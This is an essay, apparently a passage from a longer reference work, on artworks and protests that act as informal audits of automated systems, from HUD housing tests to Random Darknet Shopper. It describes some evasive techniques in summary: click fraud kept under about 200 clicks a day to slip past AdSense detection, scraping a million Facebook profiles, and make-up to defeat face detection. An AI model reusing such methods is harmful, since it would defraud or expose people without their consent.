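# Art and activism as informal audits of automated systems

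## When does an artwork or protest count as an audit?

Informal audits of automated systems are artworks, stunts, tools and campaigns that produce public evidence of how software behaves. Artists and activists have made them since the 1990s. They have run bots on websites, used programs in ways their makers didn't intend, and opened training data (the examples a model learns from) to public inspection. Their targets have included search engines, maps, face recognition and recommender systems (software that chooses and ranks what a user sees).

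An algorithm audit is a test of an automated system that infers from its inputs, outputs, code or data whether it behaves harmfully. The audit is formal when researchers, a firm, a regulator or the developer run it with a stated question, a planned method and a reported sample. An informal audit has no planned sample or method, and it may be an artwork shown in a gallery. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observe in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that "algorithmic audit" has come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm. A slightly broader usage would include every artwork about technology, and the history of the audit study gives some idea of where to set the limit.

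### From housing tests to software

In social science, an audit study is a field experiment for detecting discrimination. Researchers send people, or letters from invented people, through a real process such as renting a home, and compare how the decision-makers treat them. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) credits the method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the 1970s. In the spring of 1977, about 300 white and 300 Black testers, in matched pairs, looked for homes advertised in newspapers in 40 metropolitan areas. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) reported that Black home-seekers met discrimination in both sales and rentals.

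According to Vecchione and colleagues, auditing began earlier, with activists, before it involved statistics. In the 1940s and 1950s, before statutes protected civil rights, American civic organisations worked with researchers to document discrimination, because information was their main means of persuasion. In "community self-surveys", residents ran the study and collected the data themselves, with training from researchers. Some groups later met with the businesses they had audited to discuss the findings.

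Statistics came to dominate through the correspondence study, which replaces human testers with written applications. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, each with a very white-sounding or very African American-sounding name. White names drew 50 percent more callbacks. In the same study, according to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with African American names about 15.

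If two applications differ only in the name, and employers treat them differently, the name must have made the difference. Human testers can never be matched so exactly, and they may know what the researchers hope to find. But paper applications reveal less about hiring, because a callback is only one step in a long process. Of more than 100 hiring audits in an analysis that Vecchione and colleagues cite, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Paper applications also produce no first-hand accounts. A tester turned away by a landlord can describe the experience to a newspaper or a court, and early audits drew much of their force from such accounts.

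Audit studies also deceive people. Employers and landlords do not know they are taking part, and they spend time on applicants who do not exist. Social scientists generally accept this because the risk is small and the evidence matters, and *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) notes that courts have found the classic studies legal. But in 2001, a Columbia business school professor studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants with an invented story of food poisoning. The dean condemned the project, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued for libel and emotional distress. Sandvig and colleagues hold that only a question of great importance excuses the method, and a prankster could reasonably face the same standard.

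### Five designs for auditing a platform

Sandvig and three colleagues proposed adapting the audit study to internet platforms. One of the colleagues, Kevin Hamilton, was a practising artist who taught new media and painting. Their paper describes five designs, which Penn HCI, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, lists in its course slides on AI auditing.

A code audit examines the program itself. The paper's example is SABRE, the flight-booking system of American Airlines, which listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. In 1984 US regulators ordered the operators of booking systems to disclose their sorting criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends code audits for understanding what an algorithm is meant to do and, in machine learning, what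 it optimises for. Code is less useful for working out what results a system will produce. When the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did, and some of them fed it data to find out.

A noninvasive user audit asks a platform's users what they saw, without interfering with the platform. For its Citizen Browser project, The Markup, an American news organisation, recruited a panel of people who installed a custom browser that recorded data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts. Such a panel can establish what real people received but cannot easily establish why, because nobody has varied one factor while holding the others constant. It will also miss whatever happens to groups with too few members on the panel.

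Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of Google advertisements covered 2,184 searches for people's names. Advertisements suggesting an arrest record appeared more often beside names associated with Black people; Penn HCI's slides give the gap as 25 percent. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), Bandy's review of 62 algorithm audits, classes the study as a scrape, which means it collected data from a website automatically. A scrape of that size can prove that a pattern exists in what a public page returns, though the cause may be the platform, its advertisers or its users.

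An auditor can investigate causes with sock puppets, fake accounts that show how a system treats a certain kind of user. The method adapts the résumé experiment by replacing the invented applicant with software. In 2020, Asplund and colleagues built sock puppets that imitated users of different races. The "white" accounts received more advertisements for housing, and the "African American" ones received more for predatory rent-to-own schemes. Because the auditor controls how the accounts differ, this design supports a causal claim better than a scrape or a panel does. However, it also feeds false data into a live system, and in 2014 Sandvig and colleagues doubted that researchers could use it much under US computer-misuse law.

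Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, in which many human testers carry out assigned tasks on a platform. Hannak and colleagues used one in 2014, along with sock puppets, to look for price discrimination on sites including Walmart, Expedia and Orbitz. When real people run the same query and get different prices, the auditor knows that actual customers encounter the difference. Volunteers can do the same work without pay or much design. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of BiddingForTravel, a website where customers of the travel agent Priceline pooled their winning and losing bids for hotel rooms. Members came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline offered as advice was false. Sandvig and colleagues call this an informal collaborative audit, and it is about the closest example in their original scheme to the activist projects that followed.

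### One sighting or many

Sandvig and colleagues' main warning is that public scrutiny cannot rest on a single instance of trial-and-error use, and most artworks and stunts would not meet that standard. They give an example from YouTube in 2012, when some uploaders learned to mark videos with cleavage in the thumbnail as "responses" to popular news clips so that the recommender system would offer them next. One viewer who gets such a recommendation learns almost nothing from it, because it could have appeared for many reasons. It becomes a public problem if it happens widely. Platforms also personalise what they show, so one person's screen is a poor sample of what others see.

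Sandvig and colleagues, who give this warning, also allow that individuals can catch some harms through trial and error. They cite the economist Benjamin Edelman, who found that Google placed its own health service first for health-related searches after the company had said that it hard-coded no such rules.

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) argue more fully that amateurs can conduct audits. They define everyday algorithm auditing as the ways users "detect, understand, and/or interrogate problematic machine behaviors" through ordinary use, and they collected 15 cases. Such an audit can pass through four stages: someone starts it, usually after noticing something odd by chance; others hear about it; people form and test hypotheses; and some remedy follows. The stages may come out of order, and many audits stop early.

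The Booking.com case shows all four. Guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question found that the site turned their answers into a score of 2.5 out of 10. The site had no forum, so they warned other travellers in the text of their reviews. They separately tried different combinations of marks to see whether the score would drop below 2.5. The company later lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves. Shen and colleagues think the complaints probably helped bring about these changes.

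Small-business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's forums and sued. The press took notice, but the lawsuits failed for lack of evidence. Booking.com's guests, by contrast, had proved their point, and hardly anyone heard about it. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to judge an informal audit's findings by its publicity.

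One of the 15 cases is an artwork, ImageNet Roulette. The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen built this website so that people could see how a model trained on a well-known image collection labelled their own photographs. It fits the definition a little awkwardly because people encountered the model on a site made for that purpose, not in daily life. Shen and colleagues include it because visitors chose the pictures, then compared and argued over the results on social media without direction from the makers.

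Shen and colleagues later draw a distinction that is more useful for judging art, between instance-based and comparison-based auditing. In 2015 a programmer found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of his Black friends "gorillas". One screenshot was enough to show the problem, because the app should never do this, regardless of how often it happened or whether white people ever got the same label. Sweeney's suspicion about Google's advertisements also began with a single search, for her own name, but she needed a statistical comparison of many names to support a claim of discrimination.

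This mostly answers Sandvig and colleagues. A single case can prove that a system is capable of something, but it cannot prove that the system does it more to some people than to others, and problems arise when people use it to make that claim. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they shared their assets. Others posted similar stories, and New York's financial regulator investigated and eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing.

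### A working test

An artwork, stunt or protest can reasonably count as an informal audit if it interacts with a working system or its data, records the output, and makes a public claim about the system's behaviour that other people could check.

An audit must examine a working system, which excludes satire, fiction and simulation, however shrewd. Bandy similarly excluded 13 academic papers, including a simulation of hypothetical recommender algorithms, because the systems they studied did not face the public. Opening a training set to the public meets this requirement because the data is part of the system. As Sandvig and colleagues point out, harmful discrimination may arise from an algorithm and its data in combination.

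Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a later survey also called *Auditing Algorithms*, stress that online systems change constantly, often without notice, and leave no trace of what users saw. This makes records important. A performance may reveal something on the night, but if nobody documented it, a sceptic will have nothing to examine a month later.

An artwork or protest counts as an audit only if it makes a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, met that standard when it ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had ignored the 99 percent confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU answered that it had used the product's default of 80 percent. Choosing politicians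 made the demonstration a stunt, but it also tested a named product at a known setting and produced a countable result, so Amazon had something specific to dispute.

This test is less strict than the standard for a formal audit. Bandy's definition requires well-defined outcome metrics, which few artists supply. Passing the test also doesn't make a claim true. Yelp's business owners pass because they watched a live system, tracked which reviews disappeared, and made an accusation that others could investigate, though they never showed it was true.

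### The car in the salt circle

James Bridle's *Autonomous Trap 001* (2017) looks very much like an audit. Bridle, an artist, writer and programmer, poured two rings of salt around a car near Mount Parnassus in Greece, with a dashed ring outside a solid one. On a road, drivers may cross such a pair of lines from the dashed side but not from the solid side, so a vehicle that obeys the markings can enter the circle but not leave. The video shows a car edging back and forth inside the rings.

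"The car in the video is not autonomous," Bridle said in We Make Money Not Art's *Interview with James Bridle about human deskilling and machine understanding*. VICE's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars* includes a similar admission from a few weeks earlier. But Bridle did fit an ordinary car with cameras and sensors, drive it around for days, and train a neural network on the data to associate road conditions with speed and steering angle. The network could follow a lane and react to other vehicles in a limited way, though Bridle would not have trusted it with a life. A set of prints in the same exhibition shows which parts of the road image the network weighted most heavily, chiefly the road's edges and the white lines.

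So the trap illustrates a weakness but does not test any car. The prints record a system's output, but that system is Bridle's own experiment and doesn't carry members of the public. The video shows a person behaving as a machine might. The work therefore offers only a prediction that any vehicle trained to obey road markings would obey these, whoever laid them and whatever they were made of. This is plausible and could be checked, but Bridle did not check it, and told We Make Money Not Art that whether commercial cars had learned such rules was an open question.

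Later descriptions have been less careful than the artist. Science Gallery London's *AUTONOMOUS TRAP 001* says the car "is trapped" and cannot leave without breaking its own programming. *Cover's comment*, in the journal Tecnoscienza, which put the work on its cover, says that Bridle's equipment turned the vehicle into a self-driving car. Someone who knew the work only from these texts would think it was an experiment with a result.

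Bridle's salt circle could be turned into an audit with little extra work. A tester could lay the circle around a commercial driverless car on private ground, film several attempts to drive out, and repeat them with the salt swept away. Bridle had no such car in 2017 and cited the cost. Driverless taxis have since entered commercial service in several cities, which makes this test easier to imagine, though their operators might object.

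### Journalists and security researchers

Many people who are neither artists nor activists pass the working test as part of their jobs. Sandvig and colleagues expected algorithm audits to resemble investigative reporting more than surveys, because an algorithm audit usually targets one company, whereas a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general. One of their examples of scraping comes from a reporter for *The Atlantic*, who requested Netflix page addresses one after another until he had counted 76,897 micro-genres of film.

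Art and protest of this kind are just as close to security research. Bridle called the salt circle a potential "white hat or black hat op", hackers' terms for breaking a system to help its owner or to harm it, and also an adversarial example, an input designed to fool a machine-learning model. Many companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws, and in 2021 Twitter offered one for bias after its users showed that its image-cropping tool seemed to favour white faces.

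The professions differ in their habits and purposes, but their evidence can be identical. A reporter will normally ask the company for comment before publishing, and a security researcher will often give it time to repair the fault. An artist may do neither, and may care more about moving the audience than about getting the company to fix anything. Some projects also move between art and audit. Joy Buolamwini was a researcher working on an engineering project when face-analysis software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. She turned the experience into a talk, a widely seen video poem, and a formal audit of commercial systems.

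## How did tactical media come to test software?

Artists came to software testing through protest. In the 1990s, activists with camcorders, slots on public-access cable and early internet connections developed tactical media, a form of art and activism that uses cheap media and a system's own rules for short, disruptive actions. In their manifesto, *The ABC of Tactical Media* (1997), David Garcia and Geert Lovink wrote that tactical media happen when people "who feel aggrieved by or excluded from the wider culture" exploit do-it-yourself equipment. Garcia and Lovink also organised the Next 5 Minutes conferences on the subject. The first, in 1993, brought campaigning media artists from Western Europe and North America together with their counterparts from the former communist countries, they recall in *The DEF of Tactical Media* (1999).

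The manifesto hardly mentions software, but its theory is easy to apply there. Garcia and Lovink took the word "tactical" from the French scholar Michel de Certeau, who studied how people use the texts and products that others make for them. In his account, producers have strategies, and users respond with tactics such as tricks and poaching. Garcia and Lovink wanted tactical media to keep "questioning the premises of the channels they work with". Those premises are mostly editorial on a television channel, but many of a website's are in its code or its terms of service (the contract that sets what users may do). A user may learn of one of these rules only by breaking it.

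In 2002, Jon Ippolito, a curator at the Guggenheim Museum in New York, named the technique "creative misuse", which means using a tool against its maker's intention to show what it does or assumes. According to his *Ten Myths of Internet Art*, creative misuse separates art from other work with technology. When the video artist Nam June Paik put a magnet on a television set, he ignored both the printed instructions and the assumption that the networks control the picture. The online artists JODI exploited a bug in Netscape 1.1, an early web browser, to produce an "improper" kind of animation.

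Ippolito's concern was distinguishing art from innovation, not evidence. But anyone who misuses a tool has to find out how it responds, and artists gradually came to value what they learned this way. In *Is AI Art Net Art?*, Salvaggio (2025) describes artists and researchers as "increasingly turning to misuse to gather data about" AI systems. Such data can go out of date quickly. Ippolito notes that works made for Netscape 1.1 became unreadable when Netscape 2 came out, and Salvaggio recalls engineers repairing the faults that net artists had built on.

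### An auction of hatred

Eryk Salvaggio began as a net artist, and says that getting kicked off a platform was part of any successful net art practice. On 28 May 2001, Salvaggio offered "My Personal Hatred" for sale on eBay, in the category for antiques and art, with a first bid of 25 cents. The winner would receive Salvaggio's lasting contempt, but no threats or late-night phone calls. The work was a commission from the artists MTAA, who sold titles for websites that did not yet exist. According to MTAA's record, they subcontracted *Auction Stand for Personal Hate* (2001) to Salvaggio.

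In the 2025 talk, Salvaggio says bidding reached $50,000 before eBay cancelled the auction and added a clause requiring goods to have a material form. Salvaggio then tried to sell a drawing of the hatred, and eBay cancelled that auction too, without explanation. By this account, the auction exposed an unwritten rule and led eBay to put it in writing.

eBay was already removing intangible goods three months before anyone could bid on Salvaggio's hatred. In February 2001, Techdirt's *Selling Your Soul On eBay* (2001) reported that the site usually cancelled auctions of souls quickly, although one had just got through and sold for $400. Salvaggio's own archive page, Cybernetic Forests' *Auction Stand for Personal Hate (2001)*, describes eBay "invoking a policy" against intangible goods, which implies that the policy already existed.

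It is not certain that eBay objected to the listing because the item was intangible. A surviving copy, posted as *My Personal Hatred* under the seller name stop_flux (2001), shows 31 bids and a price of $51. By then Salvaggio had added a drawing and announced that people were bidding on "a piece of paper with a representation of my hatred". If eBay objected only to the lack of a physical object, Salvaggio had dealt with that before the price reached $50,000.

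eBay may have been applying a different rule. Olavsrud's (2001) *eBay Bans Nazi, Hate Group Memorabilia* reported on 3 May that the company was tightening its policy on listings that "promote or glorify hatred, violence or racial intolerance". Salvaggio's text ruled out hatred based on race, religion, gender or disability, but a moderator skimming titles could have missed that. The jump in price from $51 to $50,000 might also have looked like fraud. In August, after four days and 12 bids, eBay closed an auction in which another artist, Keith Townsend Obadike, offered his Blackness for sale. According to Rhizome's *Blackness for sale*, eBay closed it for "inappropriateness", a term that could apply to almost anything.

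The auction therefore showed that eBay would remove such a listing, but not which rule the listing broke. Salvaggio could have learned more by varying the goods, as the résumé studies varied the names. If eBay had left up an auction of personal goodwill, for example, the word "hatred" would probably have been the problem.

### Buying Google with its own advertisements

UBERMORGEN (Hans Bernhard and lizvlx), the media critic Alessandro Ludovico and the artist Paolo Cirio began Google Will Eat Itself in March 2005. They targeted AdSense, the programme through which Google places advertisements on other people's websites and pays the owners for clicks.

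The group built fake websites about online marketing and filled them with marketing news from elsewhere. According to a conference report from the Institute of Network Cultures, a Dutch research centre, they enrolled the sites in AdSense. Bots clicked on the advertisements, and the income was supposed to pay for Google shares. A company set up for the artwork, Google To The People, would distribute the shares to the public.

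The artists had to guess what Google's fraud detection would miss. An exhibition handout by Bernhard and Ludovico, *Deconstruction of global d-commerce* (2005), says their software stopped at about 2,500 page views and 200 clicks a day. They claimed that nobody could tell machine clicks from human ones at that level. They also asked friends and readers to visit the site and click.

In an October newsletter for *Google Will Eat Itself*, Ludovico and Cirio (2005) reported 39 shares, earnings of about $12,000 and no contact with Google. Eleven months later, their fifth newsletter (Ludovico and Cirio, 2006) put the totals at 123 shares and 126,336 clicks. That is roughly 230 clicks a day since the launch, close to the limit in the handout. If the figures are accurate, Google paid for largely automated clicks for well over a year.

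Google's legal department wrote to the artists in August 2006. In the English version on the project's website, Google (2006) states that it "was informed" about the project and quotes the artists' own description of their robots and payments. This suggests that Google learned of the scheme through publicity rather than automated fraud detection, though a lawyer would have had little reason to discuss fraud detection in such a letter. The newsletter describes the letter as friendly and says that Google knew the project was art, thought it was great, believed it was somehow illegal and asked the group to stop. But Cirio's later account, *Google Will Eat Itself (GWEI)*, says that the letter threatened legal action and requested reimbursement. A request for reimbursement would at least imply that Google had paid the artists something.

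The group also announced in March 2007 that Google had removed its site from every search index worldwide. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Call for Support* (2007) repeated the claim and described the removal as censorship. But search engines drop pages for many reasons, and a site that advertised its own click fraud could have broken several ordinary rules.

It is doubtful that the artists bought any shares. They claimed to own a growing number. Art and Electronic Media's *Google Will Eat Itself* repeats a later total from the project's website of over 800 shares, worth $405,413. But Cirio's page says only that the money "could be used" to buy shares. Rhizome's archive entry, *Google Will Eat Itself* (2008), uses the same words in a description its staff added in 2021.

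The project's countdown to full ownership of Google was certainly a joke, because a real forecast would have changed when the group's holding grew by half. The countdown was at about 202 million years in September 2006, when the group reported 123 shares, and was still at that figure in a later newsletter from Bernhard, also titled *Google Will Eat Itself*, which reported 186 shares.

The takeover was symbolic. The useful part of the work was its claim that AdSense could not recognise click fraud carried out slowly and on a small scale. Google could check this against its payment records, but outsiders had to rely on the artists' account.

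### Whole books and a million faces

In *Hacking Monopolism Trilogy*, Cirio presents the Google project and the two that followed as a trilogy in which each work used custom software to exploit a weakness in a large internet company's business model. Amazon Noir, which the Whitney Museum's *Paolo Cirio* dates to 2006, targeted the previews that Amazon showed to people who searched inside its books. The software joined the previews into complete books. Vice's *How Two Artists Stole 1 Million Facebook Profiles* reports that the artists gave these away as PDFs.

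A preview is meant to show shoppers only part of a book. If a program could collect the whole text, Amazon was limiting what each search returned but not what one visitor could gather from many searches. This finding is more specific than what the Google project produced, and easier to check, because anyone with a printed copy could compare it with the PDF. To prove where the text came from, a sceptic would also need the program or a log of its searches.

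The last of the three works was Face to Facebook, which Cirio and Ludovico launched at the Transmediale festival in Berlin on 2 February 2011. In *Face to Facebook. Stealing 1M. faces for a dating website*, Ludovico and Cirio (2011) say they had spent a few months scraping public information, including pictures, from a million Facebook profiles. They ran the profiles through face-recognition software and posted 250,000 of them on a dating site called Lovely-Faces.com, sorted by facial expression. The site had six categories, and Infopackets' *Fake Dating Site Scrapes 1 Million Facebook Profiles* mentions two of them, "climber" and "easy going".

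The performance lasted five days. The artists counted eleven threats of lawsuits, five death threats and several letters from Facebook's lawyers in response, a tally reprinted in highlike's *alessandro ludovico paolo cirio*. Cirio dealt with the lawyers openly and explained on a second website how the pair had made the dating site, although this increased his legal risk. He told Art21 Magazine (2013) that activists should "stand with their own names". The magazine concluded that the project had left Facebook's foundations intact but might have weakened its authority a little.

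The dating site, Lovely Faces, showed that two people could scrape very large numbers of public profiles over months without Facebook stopping them. People who found themselves on the site could compare the entry with their own profile, and other programmers could try the published method.

The facial categories are weaker evidence. The artist and scholar Dejan Grba credits the work with revealing the use of automated face recognition in social media (*Computer vision in tactical artificial intelligence art*, 2024). However, the artists sorted the faces with their own software, so they showed that an outsider could take Facebook's pictures and label people as "climbers" but did not test what Facebook itself did with faces.

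Cirio and Ludovico put 250,000 people on the dating site without their consent. Landlords in the housing tests were also deceived, but they usually lost only a little time. Cirio and Ludovico could have documented the scraping without publishing anyone's face, though far fewer people would have noticed the project.

### From cameras to the software behind them

Other artists were working on machine vision, the use of cameras and software to capture and interpret images. The Database of Machine Vision in Art, Games and Narratives lists 190 artworks, 36 of them related to hacking. The hacking works from the early 2000s are all about surveillance cameras. Around 2010, artists began to trick the software that interprets the images, such as face and object recognition. This date is approximate, because 36 works are a small sample and the database excludes activist projects that were never exhibited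 as art.

*CCTV – A Trail of Images* (2008) predates the change. !Mediengruppe Bitnik, the duo who later made the shopping bot Random Darknet Shopper, helped people build receivers and led them through a city, picking up the signals of surveillance cameras. When a homemade receiver shows the inside of a building, the camera's owner has clearly failed to keep the signal private, and a passer-by with the same equipment can confirm it.

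Some artists still worked with cameras. For *deus X mchn* (2017), Helena Nikonole got into internet-connected cameras, which often still have their factory passwords, and used their audio equipment to play AI-generated texts to people nearby.

Adam Harvey's *CV Dazzle* (2010) is one of the best-known works on the software side. Harvey worked with make-up artists and models to create hairstyles and make-up that stopped a program from detecting a face. This is close to a controlled test, since the same person can sit in front of the same camera with and without the make-up. The designs worked against the Viola–Jones algorithm, which was widely used at the time, but they do not work against today's face recognition, which uses deep neural networks. Harvey tells people to treat the project as a concept that needs a new design for each algorithm and face.

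### Tactical AI art and its weak points

In *Lures of Engagement* (2022), Grba calls this newer work tactical AI art and defines it as continuing the tactical media tradition by using AI to criticise AI and the businesses built on it. Artists disrupt and educate on a small scale and do not expect outright victory. They often take an existing machine-learning system, train it on unusual data and give it a new task.

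For *Decisive Camera* (2017–2018), Sebastian Schmieg asked visitors to sort photographs from the archive of the Photographers' Gallery into four categories: Problem, Solution, Past and Future. Other people could then upload a picture to the website, where a classifier gave it a percentage for each category. The categories are absurd, but they show a real limit of such classifiers, which can only assign labels that someone has given them. People could see this by uploading a picture that fit none of the four.

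Matt Richardson's *Descriptive Camera* (2012) prints a written description instead of a photograph. The description comes from a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Grba values the work for offering a glimpse of the underpaid people who label data for AI companies. The camera shows how easily a machine can hide a worker, but it provides no evidence of how many workers any company relies on or what the company pays them.

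Grba finds much of the field weak and thinks many artists know too little about art history and the context of their subject. Some neglect the idea because they are absorbed in technique, while others exaggerate their technical skill. Grba also objects to works that resemble earlier ones without acknowledging them or come with tiresomely long explanations. In Grba's account, artists and academics praise work in the field among themselves, few people check whether it had any effect elsewhere, and companies can use the artists' criticism to improve their products.

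Grba's most relevant complaint for an audit concerns the Zizi Project, by the artist Jake Elwes. For one part of it, Elwes retrained a face-generating model on about 1,000 portraits of drag performers so that it produced shifting, gender-fluid faces. Grba accepts that the project shows how training data limits what a model can produce, but points out that this was already well documented. Grba thinks the project fails at the harder task of showing how inequalities of race, gender and class enter a model and then harm people.

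In the 2022 paper, Grba allowed that tactical works may have slow, cumulative effects. By 2024 Grba was more impatient, arguing that most of them raise awareness, often more charmingly than journalism does, but change very little. Grba now seems to find even the word "tactical" too cautious, because it excuses artists from aiming at anything lasting.

An artwork could fail these political standards and still be right about a piece of software. *CV Dazzle* could show that a face detector can be fooled even if it did not reduce surveillance. Some works offer neither political effect nor evidence. In *Keep Smiling* (2022), by Varvara Guljajeva and Mar Canet, visitors play job applicants, and an AI interviewer asks them to keep smiling until they fail. Grba finds that it gives no useful insight into automated hiring and strikingly resembles Carrie Sijia Wang's *An Interview with ALEX* (2020).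 The artists invented the interviewer and fixed the result in advance, so the work cannot show how any employer's software would behave.

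## What did artists' bots reveal, and who answered for them?

In October 2014 !Mediengruppe Bitnik, the duo of Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, gave a shopping program a weekly budget and had it buy items at random from a black market. The program, *Random Darknet Shopper*, bought from real sellers, and the artists could not predict what it would order. Within a month of the opening it had bought drugs, and a Swiss prosecutor eventually had to decide whether to hold anyone responsible for buying them.

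The bot shopped on the darknet, a part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software such as Tor. According to *The Darknet* (2014), Kunst Halle Sankt Gallen's guide to the exhibition, each week the bot received $100 in bitcoin, chose an item at random from the marketplace Agora, bought it, and had the seller post it to the gallery. The exhibition ran from 18 October 2014 to 11 January 2015. Visitors saw the goods in display cases, beside a laptop on which they could watch the bot.

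The artists made no secret of the project. CoinDesk's *Here's How a Dark Market Bot Sent Ecstasy to an Art Gallery* (2014) reports that the bot's account was named "randomdarknetshopper" and its profile linked to information about the artwork. The program ran by itself except at login, when a person had to solve Agora's captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

In *Random Darknet Shopper*, the art historian Jon Lackman identifies the first purchase as a set of fire-brigade master keys. Later orders included counterfeit Diesel jeans, contraband cigarettes from Moldova, a collection of *Lord of the Rings* e-books, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, a scan of a Hungarian passport, and a fake Sprite can for hiding drugs or cash. In early November, a DVD case arrived with 10 yellow pills sealed inside, each stamped with the Twitter bird. The pills came from Germany and cost 0.1412554 bitcoin,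 about $48 at the time. Bitnik later used the seller's listing as the title of a Chaos Computer Club talk, *Ecstasy 10x yellow Twitter 120mg Mdma*.

Press accounts disagree about how much of this was legal. Vice counted 12 lawful purchases out of 13, while Splinter's *After Twitter bot makes death threat, its owner gets questioned by police* says that the bot "mainly bought drugs". The list on the artists' project page, much of which the security company Sophos (2015) reproduced, supports neither version, because it has one packet of ecstasy but also the counterfeit jeans, the passport scan and a platinum Visa card. The authorities later returned everything except the pills, which may explain Vice's figure, but returning the other items did not make it lawful to buy them.

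### What a dozen parcels can prove

In Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity*, Smoljo says Bitnik's first question in the work was how people trust each other in an anonymous market. The answer surprised the group. "We had 12 items and everything arrived," Smoljo told *The Guardian*, in an interview that Sophos quotes. One seller could not supply a handbag and refunded the bitcoin. Smoljo credited this reliability to the ratings and feedback that darknet markets had copied from Amazon and eBay.

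Nautilus likewise reports that darknet sellers rarely fail to deliver, so the result is believable, but twelve parcels are weak evidence for it. If one order in five on Agora never arrived, a buyer would still have about a 7 percent chance of receiving all 12. The sellers could also have clicked on the bot's profile and learned that their parcel was going on public display, which might have encouraged good service. The artists' count also covers only whether items arrived, not whether an item such as the master key worked. The Swiss authorities did test the ecstasy pills and found MDMA, the drug's active ingredient.

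The bot's purchases also seem unrepresentative of what Agora sold. A reporter for The World (2015) opened the site and found it mostly about drugs, and Weisskopf agreed that this impression was not inaccurate. Yet the bot's only known drug purchases are the ecstasy and perhaps some Kamagra, an impotence medicine shown in a photograph on the Exposing the Invisible page. If half of the listings under $100 had been drugs, a random dozen would include two or fewer drug listings only about 2 percent of the time. Most drug listings may have cost more than the bot could spend, or the program may not have given every listing an equal chance. Treating the purchases as a sample would require knowing exactly how the program selected them.

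Even so, the random rule brings the work much closer to an audit than a deliberate purchase would have. If Bitnik had set out to buy ecstasy, they would have proved that Agora sold it, which few people doubted. A critic could also have accused them of picking the most lurid goods for the gallery. By fixing the rule beforehand, they gave up control of the result. The World reports that they wanted to show that the darknet was more than a place to buy illegal things, and the bot could have undermined that point by buying drugs every week.

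*Darknet Market Archives (2013–2015)* contains weekly or daily copies of all the English-language darknet markets then in existence, including sellers' pages and buyers' feedback. It is far better evidence of the range of goods for sale than a dozen purchases could be. But its only evidence that parcels arrived is what buyers wrote, while buying something tests delivery directly.

Bitnik ran the bot again after Agora closed. Naked Security reports that it used AlphaBay, which the artists said was then the largest darknet market, for a London exhibition that opened in December 2015. Using the same rule on a second market is a sensible way to test whether the first result was specific to Agora, but comparing the two would have required many more purchases.

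### The pills and the prosecutor

The public prosecutor's office in St. Gallen seized the work on 12 January 2015, the morning after the exhibition closed. Its spokesman, Andreas Baumann, told Vice (2015) that the police had heard about the drugs only on the previous Friday evening, although CoinDesk had described the pills, including their colour, two months earlier. Baumann said the police came for the ecstasy because nobody should be able to get hold of it, and suggested that the artists could use other yellow pills next time. Little evidence would have been lost by doing so, because photographs, the packaging and a laboratory report can document a purchase without anyone keeping drugs in a gallery for two months.

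Bitnik had expected legal questions, so before the exhibition they consulted a lawyer, who thought the public interest in artistic experiments would justify the work. They also hoped a $100 budget would limit what the bot could get. Smoljo pointed out that gallery staff might have to collect deliveries from the post office and so end up possessing illegal drugs. Unlike the artists, the staff may not have chosen to take that risk.

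The artists told *The Guardian*, "We are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code," and never tried to blame the software. They also said that the Swiss constitution protected art in the public interest. They had a practical reason to accept responsibility after the seizure, which they could contest only as the work's owners.

The prosecutor dropped the case in April 2015, and the authorities destroyed the pills. According to the artists' summary of the order, which Vice quotes, possessing the ecstasy had been "a reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate" about the exhibition's questions, and the interest in those questions justified displaying the drugs despite a small risk to other people. Gorton (2015), in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*, quotes the artists' announcement that they and the bot "have been cleared of all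 charges", although Vice reports that they were never charged.

Vice had set out three possible outcomes: the artists were responsible but protected by the freedom of art, the artists were responsible and would face charges, or the robot was responsible. It counted the decision as the first. That seems right, but the decision is narrower than the headlines about robots and crime suggest. The reasons in the artists' summary concern possessing and showing the drugs, which people did, but not who placed the order. Weisskopf disputed even the possession, because the police had not found drugs in anyone's pockets. There was no trial, so no court considered the argument.

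The case would have been fairly easy anyway. The artists picked a market known for drugs, paid for the goods, and gave a delivery address. Somebody who chooses from a catalogue by throwing a dart has still placed the order. Bitnik did not know which item would come, but they knew what kinds could, and they had asked a lawyer about it.

### A threat made from old tweets

In February 2015, a month after the seizure, the Amsterdam developer Jeffry van der Goot said on Twitter that the police had questioned him about a death threat written by his bot. The bot recombined random chunks of van der Goot's tweets into new sentences, according to Splinter. One of these sounded like a threat about a coming event in Amsterdam. Digital Journal's *Police question man after Twitter bot makes death threats* adds that the bot was replying to another bot, and that van der Goot deleted his bot at the police's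 request.

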